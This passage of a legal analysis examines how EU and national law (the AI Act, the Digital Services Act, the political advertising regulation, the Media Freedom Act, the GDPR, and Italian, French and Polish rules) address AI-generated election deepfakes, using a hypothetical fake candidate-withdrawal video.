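| 91 | Request documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it |
| 93 | Order a company to comply, reduce risks, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
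| 101 | Fine a company up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A company also risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer or refuses access. But according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues". These can settle a technical question quickly, but they take place out of public view.

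The lawyer Andreas Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first formal requests went out on 24 August, a week earlier than the date Mills gives. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* also separates two sets of requests that Mills combines. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Some developers of the most advanced models received questions about protection against theft, access for outside evaluators and the monitoring of use after release. Answers about monitoring could help the AI Office judge whether companies would notice an influence operation.

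Since then, the AI Office has concentrated on AI agents that broke into outside organisations' computer systems. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies for more details, including how they had changed their risk assessments. None of the reported requests concerns elections or disinformation. In January 2026, the Commission began investigating Grok over sexual images, under the Digital Services Act.

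The AI Office's priorities are understandable, since the break-ins had already happened and nobody has shown that a model changed a European election. The Office also has limited staff. Before its new powers began, only 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe. In an open letter that Uuk describes, several organisations and two members of the European Parliament warned that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. For harmful manipulation, that would mean testing models in the languages of countries about to vote.

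## What must large platforms do about AI-generated political content?

Large platforms must act on illegal content once they know about it, and the very largest must also reduce the risks that lawful content creates for elections. The Digital Services Act does not require any platform to delete a false political video that breaks no other law. Whether the withdrawal video stays online until polling day therefore depends mainly on national law and the platform's own rules.

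### Illegal content

Article 3(h) of the Digital Services Act defines illegal content as information that breaks EU law or the law of a member state, provided the national law is compatible with EU law. The same false claim about a candidate can therefore be illegal content in a member state that punishes election lies but lawful in another.

Under Article 16, anyone can report illegal content to the service that hosts it, whatever the service's size. The notice should include the content's exact location and the reasons it is illegal. A host is not liable for its users' posts if it does not know they are illegal, or if it removes them quickly once it does. A notice counts as knowledge only if a careful host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. Article 8 forbids any general obligation to monitor what users upload, so a member state cannot order a platform to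 check every video for forged footage of politicians.

Platforms must give priority to notices from "trusted flaggers", organisations that a national regulator has recognised for their expertise, but the platform still decides whether to act on a notice. National courts and authorities can also order platforms to remove content. Article 9 of the Digital Services Act sets out what such an order must contain, but the power to issue it comes from other laws.

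The Act requires timely decisions but sets no fixed deadline for removal. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) contrast this with new rules in the United States and the United Kingdom, which give platforms 48 hours to remove sexual deepfakes. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. Most of this harm occurs on small sites, often outside the EU, which the Act's strictest duties do not cover. Even under a 48-hour limit, a platform could leave the withdrawal video up for most of the remaining campaign.

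### Lawful but harmful content

Under Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act, very large platforms must assess at least once a year how their services could harm "civic discourse and electoral processes", among other interests, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. These duties cover lawful content too, but they concern the platform's systems rather than individual posts. A single false video therefore does not prove a breach, but a recommendation system that repeatedly spreads such videos to millions of people might.

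Article 34 also covers risks that involve no false statements. X gave Grok an instruction that slanted how it explained posts about abortion. This was a design choice, so X would have to consider its effect on public debate. However, DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* points out that platforms have no duty to give candidates balanced reach. It notes suspicions that X's algorithm favoured some parties in the German election, and says that candidates depend more on such algorithms now that most large platforms refuse political advertising.

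A platform can deal with a single post faster under its own terms of use. These may prohibit content that the law allows, as Meta's did when it removed the fake bulletin about Catherine Connolly for impersonation. Article 14 requires every platform to publish its rules and to apply them carefully, objectively and proportionately, with regard to users' fundamental rights. A platform that prohibits forged statements attributed to candidates therefore cannot enforce that rule only for the candidates it favours.

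### Is an unlabelled deep fake illegal content?

Three of the four senders in the running example break Article 50 of the AI Act by publishing the withdrawal video without a label. If that made the video itself illegal content, anyone could report it and the platform would have to act, even in a country with no law against election lies.

The definition is broad enough to support this argument, because it covers breaches of EU law on any subject. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) accept that the definition might cover content that breaks the AI Act's labelling rules. But they cite the legal scholars Feltes and Kumkar, who think a missing label is unlikely to oblige a platform to remove anything.

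Feltes and Kumkar are probably right. Under Recital 136 of the AI Act, the labelling requirement "should not influence" a platform's decision on whether reported content is illegal. The breach is also only the missing label, which the deployer can add without changing the message. And if a missing label made content illegal, a campaign team's video could be illegal when a supporter's identical copy was lawful. The platform would then have to investigate who posted each copy, because it usually cannot tell from a video whether that person acted professionally. The Court of Justice could still decide otherwise.

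### The platform's own label

Article 35(1)(k) of the Digital Services Act lists "prominent markings" on deep fakes, and a simple tool for users to declare them, among the measures that very large platforms can use to reduce risk. It describes this content much as the AI Act defines a deep fake, but the two provisions work differently.

| | AI Act, Article 50(4) | Digital Services Act, Article 35(1)(k) |
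|---|---|---|
| Who adds the label | The deployer | The very large platform |
| Legal force | A direct duty | One possible measure against a risk the platform must reduce |
| How the content was made | With AI | With any technique |
| Personal posts | Mostly exempt | Included |
| Text | Some text on public affairs | Not included |
| Highest fine for a company | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 6 per cent of worldwide turnover, for failing to reduce the risk |

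Platform labels can therefore fill two gaps in the AI Act. Neither the supporter nor a party that merely reposts the withdrawal video has a clear duty to label it, but the platform can label it in both cases. Rijsbosch and colleagues also read the provision as covering deceptive videos made with ordinary editing software, or "cheap fakes", which the AI Act does not cover.

Article 35(1)(k) is weak because it creates no direct duty to label deep fakes. A platform may choose another effective measure, such as recommending them less often. It must also recognise a deep fake before it can act, and audits have found that platforms miss many. The Act does not specify how platforms should recognise deep fakes, what the label should look like or what should happen when a platform labels a genuine recording by mistake.

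### The 2024 election guidelines

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) explain what these general duties mean during elections. A platform that does not follow the guidelines must prove to the Commission that its own measures are equally effective, according to a press release that the European Audiovisual Observatory quotes.

The guidelines distinguish between making AI-generated content and spreading it. A very large service with a built-in image generator or chatbot should make the tool's output detectable as AI-generated, especially when it shows candidates or parties. The service should test the tool for election risks before releasing it, block requests that break its rules, take election information from official sources where possible, and warn users that answers may contain errors.

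A platform that spreads content should label deep fakes and keep the label on them when other users share them on the same platform. Its terms should "significantly decrease the reach and impact" of AI-generated falsehoods about the electoral process. The Commission also recommends rules against impersonating candidates, limits on how far recommendation systems amplify deceptive AI content, and links to official information. A link to the list of candidates would help more against the withdrawal video than an AI label, because voters would see that the candidate is still running.

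Platforms should have these measures in place one to six months before the electoral period, depending on the risk, and keep them for at least a month after the vote. They should have enough moderators who know the local language and politics, and should consider setting up a special team for each election. The European Commission also wants them to show that their moderation does not favour particular candidates. For local and regional elections, the measures apply only if the platform finds a risk in its assessment.

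The guidelines leave platforms much freedom. The Commission says platforms should only "consider" many of the measures, or should take them only as far as is technically feasible. It tells platforms to check whether their measures work, for example by testing different label designs on different groups of users, but it sets no target. A platform that labels half of all deep fakes and one that labels nearly all of them could both argue that they follow the guidelines.

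### The Code of Conduct on Disinformation

The Code of Conduct on Disinformation began as a self-regulatory code of practice and became part of the Digital Services Act's system on 1 July 2025. Signing is still voluntary, but independent auditors now check every year whether very large platforms that have signed keep their commitments. Rijsbosch and colleagues describe the code as a benchmark for judging how platforms handle disinformation.

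The code's signatories include the companies behind Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. They commit to policies against manipulative uses of generative AI, including warnings to users and active efforts to detect such content. But signatories do not have to accept every commitment. Before the code gained its new status, Google told the Commission that it would not add fact-checks to search results or YouTube videos. X left the earlier code in 2023. It is still bound by Articles 34 and 35, but it has made no commitments under the code against which the Commission could check its conduct.

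For the candidate in the running example, the most useful part of the code is the Rapid Response System. During an election, fact-checkers and civil society groups that take part in the code can use it to alert platforms to urgent cases. The platform then decides what to do under its own terms and the law, so an alert does not guarantee action. But the alert reaches staff who handle election problems, which may save the candidate several hours.

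### The 2026 draft

On 10 November 2026, the Commission published a revised draft of the election guidelines and invited comments until 23 November. The European Commission's *Targeted consultation on the draft revised election guidelines* lists five main changes:

- **Foreign interference.** Platforms should detect coordinated fake accounts early and dismantle the networks behind them.
- **Recommendation systems.** Platforms should assess suspicious trends before they go viral and test their algorithms for manipulation before every national election. They should also keep a record of changes to those systems in the six months before a vote.
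- **AI-generated content.** Deep fakes should have clear labels that remain when people share them, and illegal deep fakes of candidates "should come down fast".
- **Candidates.** Platforms should give all candidates a dedicated contact channel and deal quickly with threats, harassment and impersonation.
- **Accountability.** Platforms should report on their measures within 30 days of an election and publish a version of the report.

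The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together the national regulators, discussed the revision on 19 November and expected the Commission to adopt it before the end of the year. It is also working on an incident protocol.

The dedicated channel would help the candidate most, because she could report the withdrawal video directly instead of relying on a newspaper to call the platform, as happened in Ireland. The promise about deep fakes is of limited help to her because it covers only illegal ones, and the Commission's summary does not define "fast" in hours. The record of algorithm changes would help investigators find out, months later, why a video spread.

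The European Commission calls the draft "content-neutral" and says that it does not ask platforms to delete lawful content. The first claim is harder to defend than the second, because the 2024 guidelines already asked platforms to make content less prominent if fact-checkers had found it false, which requires judging what the content says. Reducing a post's reach interferes with speech less than deleting it, but can still mean that nobody sees the post before a vote.

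### Are chatbots very large services?

OpenAI reported about 120 million average monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to September 2025, far above the 45 million threshold. But the strictest duties begin only after the Commission designates a service, and it appears not to have designated any stand-alone chatbot by July 2026. That month, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe called for general-purpose AI systems such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to be classed as very large search engines (MLex, 2026). The group had tested how chatbots answered questions about the Hungarian election and found their guidance often "unreliable" and "inconsistent".

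Chatbots are hard to classify partly because they have several functions. A chatbot resembles a search engine when it searches the web and summarises the results, but not when it writes a poem from its training data. The Commission could designate only the search function, but users may not notice when a conversation moves between search and other functions.

Designation under the Digital Services Act would add a duty that the AI Act lacks. The company would have to assess how its service affects elections, even if the effects did not come from the "high-impact capabilities" on which the AI Act's rules for models depend. This duty would be well suited to a chatbot that mistakenly tells voters a candidate has withdrawn. Grok already falls under the Digital Services Act as part of X.

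### Enforcement so far

Only the Commission can enforce the duty to reduce election risks. Each member state has its own regulator for the Act, called a Digital Services Coordinator. During elections, the coordinators' role is to share information and connect platforms with the right authorities, according to the European Board for Digital Services' *DSA Elections Toolkit for Digital Services Coordinators* (2025). They can organise meetings before a campaign, set up contact channels and rehearse emergencies. For early elections, which leave little time to prepare, the toolkit recommends concentrating on those channels and on handling complaints.

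The main test of the election duties is the case against TikTok. The Commission opened it on 17 December 2024, after Romanian authorities reported large disinformation campaigns on the platform during a presidential election that the country's Constitutional Court annulled. According to the notice reproduced in *Rights to Political Participation and Free Elections*, the Commission is examining TikTok's recommendation systems, particularly whether networks of fake accounts or automated tools could exploit them. It is also examining its policies on political advertising and paid political content.

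Almost two years later, the Commission was still collecting evidence. DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026) reports that spokesperson Thomas Regnier said on 8 October that other European elections could supply further evidence and that TikTok could face a fine of up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover. TikTok has said that it removed six covert networks aimed at Romanian users in 2024, but this does not establish whether its response was adequate.

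The Commission has moved further on a different complaint about TikTok. On 6 November 2026, it reached the preliminary view that TikTok's "For You" feed breaches the Act because the feed draws users into repeated videos about subjects such as sadness or body image. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* concerns mental health, but the same approach could apply to elections, since the Commission examined how the feed selects videos without having to decide whether any single video was unlawful.

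X received the first fine under the Digital Services Act on 5 December 2025. As Sekwenz and colleagues explain, the €120 million fine was for misleading "verified" badges, an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstacles for researchers who wanted data. The badges matter in elections because users could buy them without proving who they were, which makes it easier to pose as a candidate or a newspaper. X has challenged the fine before the General Court.

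The fine covered only part of what the Commission was investigating. When the Commission opened its case against X in December 2023, it also asked whether the company did enough against illegal content and information manipulation, including through Community Notes, which lets users add context to posts. On 26 January 2026, prompted by a flood of sexual deepfakes, the Commission opened a new investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of Grok before releasing its functions in the EU. It also extended the older case to X's plan to let Grok help choose which posts users see. This extension could matter more for elections, because one company's model would control much of what X's users read about politics.

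The fine against X came almost two years after the case opened. At that speed, enforcement comes too late to help a candidate in the current election, though it can change how a platform prepares for the next one.

### Safeguards for people whose posts disappear

A platform that removes a post, reduces its reach or suspends an account must normally send the user a statement of reasons under Article 17. The platform must say what it did, whether software made the decision, which law or term of use it relied on and how the user can object. This duty is especially important for reduced reach, which users might otherwise never notice. Platforms also send these statements to a public database. Research on that database, which Rijsbosch and colleagues cite, found that platforms mostly responded to "synthetic media" by limiting its visibility rather than by labelling it.

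Users then have at least six months to complain to the platform for free, and the platform must not leave the decision to software alone. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform keeps it. Both groups can take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. These bodies normally have 90 days to decide, and their decisions do not bind the platform. According to Commission figures, they overturned about half of the platform decisions in the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. People mainly pursue disputes they expect to win, so this rate cannot be applied to all moderation decisions. Users can also go to court, and news outlets have some further protection under the European Media Freedom Act.

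Very large platforms must also consider freedom of expression before any dispute arises. Article 34(1)(b) of the Digital Services Act lists harm to fundamental rights among the risks they assess, so they must reduce the risk that their own rules remove too much satire. According to Sekwenz and colleagues, the Act does not say how to carry out this assessment or which right should prevail when two conflict, and there is hardly any case law to help. They propose a series of questions that would make a platform record which right it affects, how seriously, and why the interference is justified. An auditor could then at least see whether the platform had considered the satirist's rights as well as the candidate's.

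None of these safeguards works well in three days. The 90-day procedure suits an artist or a shopkeeper better than someone commenting on an election, who may need a decision before the vote.

### Does the Act lead to censorship?

Senior US officials say that the Digital Services Act leads to censorship outside the EU. In a July 2025 report, the Republican majority on the House Judiciary Committee argued that the Act forces American companies to censor speech worldwide, because platforms prefer to apply one set of rules everywhere. In December 2025, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner most closely associated with the Act, and four European campaigners from entering the United States.

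The critics have some evidence. In August 2024, Breton wrote to Elon Musk, the owner of X, to remind him of the platform's duties concerning harmful content. Musk was about to broadcast an interview with Donald Trump. The Commission later said it had not agreed to the letter's timing or wording. The committee also cited an exercise from a Commission workshop that treated the phrase "we need to take back our country" as illegal hate speech. The phrase appeared as a reply to a meme that called a woman in a headscarf a terrorist. That context makes the example less alarming, though many lawyers would still hesitate to call the reply illegal.

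Supporters of the Digital Services Act respond that it gives the Commission no power to order the deletion of a lawful post, and that the fine on X was not for failing to remove speech. The Commission also said in 2025 that platforms made more than 99 per cent of their moderation decisions under their own terms of service, and that orders from public authorities accounted for less than 0.001 per cent.

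These figures show that governments rarely order removals, but they don't rule out indirect pressure, which is the more serious worry. A company that faces a fine of 6 per cent of its turnover for a vaguely defined risk to "civic discourse" may delete lawful posts to be safe, and the database will record this as the company's own choice. The Future of Free Speech, a think tank, found in 2024 that at least 87 per cent of deleted comments on the Facebook pages and YouTube channels it studied in France, Germany and Sweden were lawful. But the owners of those pages and channels may have deleted many of them, and platforms removed lawful content long before the Act existed. Nobody has yet shown how much the Act has affected the removal of lawful content.

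European and American free-speech groups have pressed for better safeguards without rejecting the Act. *EFF and ARTICLE 19 Submission to the European Commission* (York, 2026) reports that the two organisations commented jointly on draft guidelines for trusted flaggers. Both have long wanted the Act to protect free expression and keep the limits on platforms' liability. The evidence supports this position better than the claim that the Act is a censorship law. The text protects speakers more than its American critics acknowledge, but much depends on what officials say to platforms in private. The elections toolkit, for instance, restricts its specific examples and case studies to internal use. If the Commission's contacts with platforms about each election were published after the vote, outsiders could check whether officials had asked platforms to remove lawful posts.

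On 4 December 2026, the Commission began collecting evidence for an evaluation of the Act. The evaluation will cover the reporting of illegal content, complaints, out-of-court disputes and codes of conduct, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026).

### The withdrawal video in the last three days

If the video appears on a Thursday morning before a Sunday vote, the candidate should report it at once as impersonation under the platform's terms and, if national law forbids it, as illegal content. She should also tell the election authority and the Digital Services Coordinator, who may have a direct contact at the platform. Fact-checkers can use the Rapid Response System that morning.

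A platform that follows the 2024 guidelines would stop recommending the video while it checks the facts, which should take minutes once the election authority confirms that the candidate is still running. It would then label every copy, link to the official list of candidates and enforce its ban on impersonation. Any automatic removal should exclude news reports about the hoax.

The four senders give the platform different reasons to act.

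| Sender | Strongest ground for the platform to act | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign team | Impersonation of a candidate | Suspending the party's whole account would also silence lawful campaigning |
| Private supporter | Impersonation; the platform can add its own label | The supporter may have meant it as a joke |
| News site | Impersonation in the video | The article stays on the site, which is not a very large platform |
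| Foreign contractor | Fake accounts that pose as local voters | New accounts can appear as fast as the platform closes old ones |

If the platform refuses, the candidate has few quick remedies under the Act. When a lawful video breaks the platform's terms, she can complain about the refusal, but the Act does not guarantee an answer before Sunday. The Commission can order urgent interim measures if it sees signs of a breach and a risk of serious damage to users, but one video would rarely show that the platform's systems had failed. Her best chance of forcing a removal is to go to a national court, but this would work only if the video is illegal under national law.

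## What do the rules on political advertising, media, personal data and national crimes add?

National law adds the most protection against the fake withdrawal video. Some member states make it a crime to spread such a fake, and others let a court stop it within a day or two. The EU's political advertising rules mostly apply only when someone pays to spread the video, and its media law protects news outlets rather than candidates. EU data protection law lets the candidate demand erasure, but the process is too slow to help in the last days of a campaign.

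### What counts as a political advertisement?

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) took full effect on 10 October 2025, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke (2025). It contains the first definition of political advertising in EU law, as the researcher Max van Drunen points out. A message from a party, a candidate or another political actor counts as political advertising unless it is purely private or commercial. A message from anyone else counts if it is "liable and designed" to influence a vote or a legislative process. The definition covers messages normally produced for payment, as well as a party's in-house work and advertising campaigns.

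Most of the duties depend on payment. Recital 47 excludes posts that users upload and platforms spread for free, unless a third party paid the user. The campaign team can therefore post the withdrawal video on the party's account without the notices that advertisements need. If the party pays the platform to promote the post, the full rules apply. The regulation does not cover the supporter, because nobody paid for the video and political opinions expressed in a personal capacity are not advertising. It probably does not cover the news site either, unless someone paid for the article.

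A paid political advertisement must carry a label that identifies it as one and names the sponsor. It must also link to a transparency notice, which gives the amount spent, the source of the money, the election concerned and whoever ultimately controls the sponsor. Online advertisements go into a public European repository, so that journalists and rivals can find advertisements they were never shown. The notice must disclose whether AI helped choose the audience, but need not disclose whether AI made the advertisement.

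The regulation does not require advertisements to be true. Article 2(2) leaves their content to other EU laws and to the member states, so a paid version of the withdrawal video would comply if its label and notice were correct. But voters would see from the label that the news of the candidate's withdrawal came from her rival, which would make many of them suspicious, and the candidate would know whom to sue. In the last month before a vote, publishers must deal with reports of missing or false information within 48 hours. National authorities can impose fines of up to 6 per cent of the sponsor's annual income or budget.

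Article 4 forbids member states from adding their own transparency rules for political advertising. A country that copied South Australia's duty to label AI material in political advertisements might therefore breach EU law. It would have more freedom to copy South Australia's ban on depicting people in electoral advertisements without their consent, because that rule concerns content.

### Targeting and foreign sponsors

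A rival party would gain most from the withdrawal video if only the candidate's supporters saw it, because her campaign and the press might then not learn of it until after the vote. The regulation makes such targeting difficult. Personal data may be used to target an online political advertisement only if the advertiser or platform collected it from the people concerned and those people explicitly consented to its use for political advertising. The regulation forbids profiling based on political opinions, religion, health or other sensitive data, even with consent. Advertisers also may not target anyone they know to be at least a year below voting age.

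Parties may still write to their own members and subscribers. These limits also apply to a party's in-house online advertising, although the duties on labels and notices do not. Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailored arguments were hardly more persuasive than general ones, so the better reason for the limits is that they make it harder to hide a message from people who could expose it.

In the three months before an election or referendum, companies may provide political advertising services for that vote only to sponsors that are EU citizens, foreign residents with the right to vote in it, or organisations established in the EU that nobody outside the EU ultimately owns or controls. Member states may set a longer period.

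The ban arguably covers the foreign contractor, who buys no advertising space but is paid by a foreign state to make and spread a message designed to influence the vote. Recital 47 excludes only unpaid users, so the contractor can be seen as selling a political advertising service to a forbidden sponsor. The regulation applies wherever the provider and sponsor are based. In practice, a foreign state can hide behind a company registered in the EU, because the rule relies on sponsors' own declarations. Advertising companies must question a declaration that is obviously wrong, but they have no general duty to investigate who is behind a client.

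### What happened when Google and Meta stopped selling political advertising?

Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop selling political advertising in the EU before the new rules took effect. Meta made a similar announcement in July 2025, and both companies had stopped by early October. Google objected that the rules' definition of political advertising was too broad to apply reliably to millions of advertisements, and Meta called the requirements unworkable.

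The companies had some grounds for complaint. The European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising* shows that it adopted the format for labels and notices on 9 July 2025, three months before the deadline, and published its guidelines only in October. The definition of political advertising can also cover a charity that advertises in support of a clean-air law. But Google had decided to leave the market eleven months before the rules applied, and both companies had run archives of political advertisements for years. Political advertising was a small part of their revenue, so leaving may have been cheaper than complying.

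Having left the political advertising market, Google and Meta should now reject any advertisement about a candidate, which closes the easiest paid route for the withdrawal video. But the ban depends on detection, and someone who does not declare an advertisement as political may still get it through. Campaigns have also moved their effort to unpaid posts, where recommendation systems determine who sees a message. The Dutch page with 74 million views reached its audience before the rules took full effect, but the duties on labels and notices would not have covered its free posts anyway.

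The withdrawal also affects parties unequally. A small party with few followers loses one way to pay to reach voters in a single town, while a politician with a large following loses little. This conflicts with the regulation's aim of supporting open debate. The transparency rules may still be worthwhile, because they also apply to newspapers, local websites and other companies that continue to sell political advertising.

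Researchers have also lost information. Van Drunen describes how the regulation gives them new data through advertisement libraries and access requests, but a platform that sells no political advertising has little to put in one. In September 2025, transparency campaigners reported that Google had removed seven years of European political advertisements from its public archive.

### Does media law shield AI disinformation?

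The European Media Freedom Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1083, addresses the risk that platforms remove genuine journalism. Since August 2025, Article 18 has required very large platforms to notify recognised media outlets before removing or restricting the outlets' content under the platform's own terms. The platform must explain its reasons and allow 24 hours for a reply, or less in a crisis, but it can then remove or restrict the content even if the outlet objects.

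To qualify, an outlet must declare that it discloses who owns it, is editorially independent of governments and parties, and is subject to a regulator or a widely recognised system of self-regulation. It must also declare that it does not publish AI-generated content without human review or editorial control, a condition similar to the one that exempts AI-written text from labelling under the AI Act. The news site in the running example cannot honestly make this declaration, because nobody reads its articles before publication. A platform may therefore remove its video without the 24-hour notice.

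Groups that work against disinformation fear that Article 18 will protect dishonest outlets. An outlet fills in the declaration itself, and a platform cannot easily see whether an editor reviewed an article. If the AI site lied and the platform believed it, the video could stay up for a third of the remaining campaign while the platform waited for a reply. Press organisations, by contrast, think platforms should not judge journalism at all, and that a day's notice is weak protection if the same platform then judges the outlet's reply.

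The risk that fake news sites will exploit a loophole is smaller than feared, because platforms can reject a declaration and must ask the national regulator when they doubt that an outlet is properly supervised. Platforms also do not have to give the notice when they remove illegal content or act to reduce systemic risks under the Digital Services Act. A platform could use this second exception to immediately stop recommending the withdrawal video.

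Established outlets that serve a government or party are a harder problem. Hungary's pro-government media, which circulated the invented "programme" of the Tisza party, employ editors who can approve AI-generated text, so the condition about human review would not exclude them. In the middle of a campaign, a platform would have to challenge their claim to be independent. But Article 18 can help an honest broadcaster that shows part of the withdrawal video to expose it. Automatic filters may mistake the report for another copy of the hoax, and the notice gives the broadcaster a chance to explain.

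### Is a deep fake personal data?

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The withdrawal video is personal data because it shows the candidate's face, imitates her voice and makes a claim about her. False information also counts, since the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate would otherwise be pointless.

The video probably also counts as sensitive data. Article 9 gives extra protection to information that reveals political opinions, and a statement about standing for a party or leaving its campaign reveals them. The exception for information that a person has clearly made public herself covers her real candidacy but not her invented withdrawal.

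She can require the "controller", the person or body that decides why and how to use the data, to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. She can also object to the use of her data, demand its erasure because the sender had no legal ground for using it, and claim damages. Erasure suits a forged video better than correction, since there is no accurate version to restore.

Data protection law can apply to the supporter, even though the Commission's guidelines on AI labels largely excuse them. The GDPR exempts "purely personal or household" activity, but the Court of Justice held in *Lindqvist* (2003) that this exemption does not cover publishing information about others on the open internet. In *Buivids* (2019), the court applied the same reasoning to a man who posted a video of police officers on YouTube. The supporter is therefore a controller if they post the video publicly, but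 not if they only show it to two friends. The GDPR may not apply to the foreign contractor, because it covers controllers outside the EU mainly when they offer goods or services to people in the Union or monitor their behaviour.

The accuracy rule can also apply when no one has made a deep fake. In March 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority that ChatGPT had falsely described a Norwegian man as the murderer of two of his children. A candidate could make a similar complaint about a chatbot that wrongly tells voters she has withdrawn from the election.

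Slowness is again the main weakness. A controller normally has up to a month to answer a request, and an investigation by a data protection authority takes longer. The candidate's best hope is a national court that can issue an urgent order based on the GDPR.

### Must platforms check before they publish?

The ruling in *X v Russmedia* of 2 December 2025 could give data protection law much more force against platforms. On a Romanian online marketplace, an unknown person had posted an advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The marketplace removed the advertisement within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it.

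The Court of Justice held that the marketplace was a controller of the personal data in the advertisement. PwC's *ECJ* explains that, before publication, the operator must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data and check whether the advertiser is the person the data concerns. If not, the operator must refuse the advertisement unless it verifies that this person has explicitly consented or another GDPR exception applies. It cannot avoid these duties by relying on the EU rules that protect hosts from liability for users' content. Wilson Sonsini's *CJEU Rules on Online Marketplaces' Liability for User Content Under the GDPR* (2025) describes this as a departure from long-standing case law on hosting services.

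Lawyers disagree about whether the ruling extends to social networks. Greenberg Traurig's *CJEU's Russmedia Decision Expands Platform Controller Duties Under GDPR* argues that it covers other platforms that host users' content, because it combines principles the court had already established. Woods (2025), a law professor, notes that others question how far the ruling's points apply outside the facts of the case. A social network resembles Russmedia's marketplace in that it arranges users' posts and earns money from them. But Russmedia's terms also gave it broad rights to use the advertisements for its own purposes, and an advertisement for sexual services is easier to recognise as sensitive than a remark in a political discussion.

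If the ruling covered every social-media post, a platform would have to examine the withdrawal video before publishing it and would probably have to refuse it. It would also have to examine every post that attributes a political opinion to someone. A voter who wrote that a neighbour supported the far right might need the neighbour's consent. Platforms would probably respond by blocking far too much political speech, so courts have good reason to limit the ruling to services and content similar to those in the case.

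### The exception for journalism and art

Article 85 of the GDPR requires member states to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression, including journalism and artistic work. They do this differently, so the same post can have more protection in one country than in another. The right to erasure does not apply where keeping the data is necessary for free expression.

The journalism exception can also cover people who are not professional journalists. In *Buivids*, the Court of Justice accepted that a private person's video could qualify if its sole purpose was to give the public information, opinions or ideas. A voter who posts a clip of the withdrawal video to warn others can therefore invoke the exception. The campaign team can hardly invoke it for a statement it invented. The operator of the AI news site has a better argument if he believed the rumour, but he could not keep the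 story online on that basis once he knew it was false. A comedian could rely on artistic expression, especially if the audience could tell that the content was a joke.

### National crimes and urgent court orders

Elections remain largely a national matter, and national laws on election lies differ widely. The table compares rules in four countries that could apply to the withdrawal video.

| Country | What the law covers | Penalty or remedy | Speed |
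|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Harmful, deceptive AI fakes spread without the person's consent | One to five years in prison | No fixed deadline; a judge can order a seizure before trial |
| Italy | Using AI to deceive people into voting against their will or not voting | Two to six years in prison | The same |
| France | AI-generated images or words of a person published without consent, unless clearly artificial or labelled | Up to two years in prison and a €45,000 fine if online | No fixed deadline |
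| France | False claims spread online deliberately, on a massive scale and by artificial or automated means before a national vote | Court order to stop the spread | Ruling within 48 hours |
| Poland | Untrue campaign material | Ban, correction, apology or payment to charity | Ruling within 24 hours |
| Denmark (bill) | Realistic digital imitations of a person shared without consent | Removal and damages under an earlier draft | No election deadline in that draft |

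Because of these differences, platforms may have to block a video in one country and leave it online in another.

### Italy's prison sentences

Italy's AI law, *Legge 23 settembre 2025 n. 132* (2025), added Article 612-quater to the criminal code. Picotti, a scholar of criminal law, describes this article as one of two new crimes in the law that are already in force. It punishes anyone who causes a person unjust harm by spreading AI-falsified images, video or voices without consent, if the material could mislead people into thinking it is genuine. Prosecutors usually need a complaint from the victim to bring a case.

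This offence closes two gaps in the AI Act. It has no exemption for unpaid personal activity, so it can cover the supporter. It can also cover a party that knowingly reposts the supporter's video, because the crime is spreading a fake rather than making one. The same law raised the penalty for an older offence, deceiving people about the exercise of their political rights, when the offender uses AI. That offence fits the withdrawal video even better, since the video could keep the candidate's supporters at home. But a minimum of one or two years in prison would be hard to justify under human rights law if the offender were a private person with a small audience.

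Creatori di Futuro's *Deepfake al voto, l'Italia ha un'opportunità di leadership europea* argues that criminal trials are too slow for election campaigns. It mentions a deepfake from a politician that showed a furious crowd chasing Stefania Proietti, the president of Umbria. Parties had signed a pledge not to use deepfakes against opponents, but the pledge carried no penalties.

The Procura di Rovigo, a public prosecutor's office in north-eastern Italy, is investigating manipulated election posters that appeared in several towns in November 2025. After the person affected complained, police carried out searches, seized computer equipment and collected footage from road cameras. The suspects are presumed innocent, and the case is at a preliminary stage, so it does not yet show how courts will apply the AI offence.

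Italy's opposition Democratic Party proposed a bill meant to provide a quicker remedy. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Not only Ai* reports that the bill, due before the Chamber of Deputies in late February 2026, would ban AI-manipulated content intended to deceive voters during election and referendum campaigns. The communications authority could order the removal of such content and fine platforms that refused. According to a negative opinion in the Chamber's records, the bill overlapped with the new AI law, which already contains the deep-fake offence and tells the government to create powers to stop unlawful AI content. Those powers would make the bill less necessary only if someone could use them within hours.

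### France's 48-hour procedure

France has had a fast procedure against election falsehoods since 2018. A candidate, party, prosecutor or other interested person can ask a judge in Paris to stop a false claim from spreading online. They can do this from three months before the month of a national or European election until the vote is over. The judge has 48 hours to decide, and an appeal court has another 48. The judge can send the order to a platform, so nobody has to identify the sender first.

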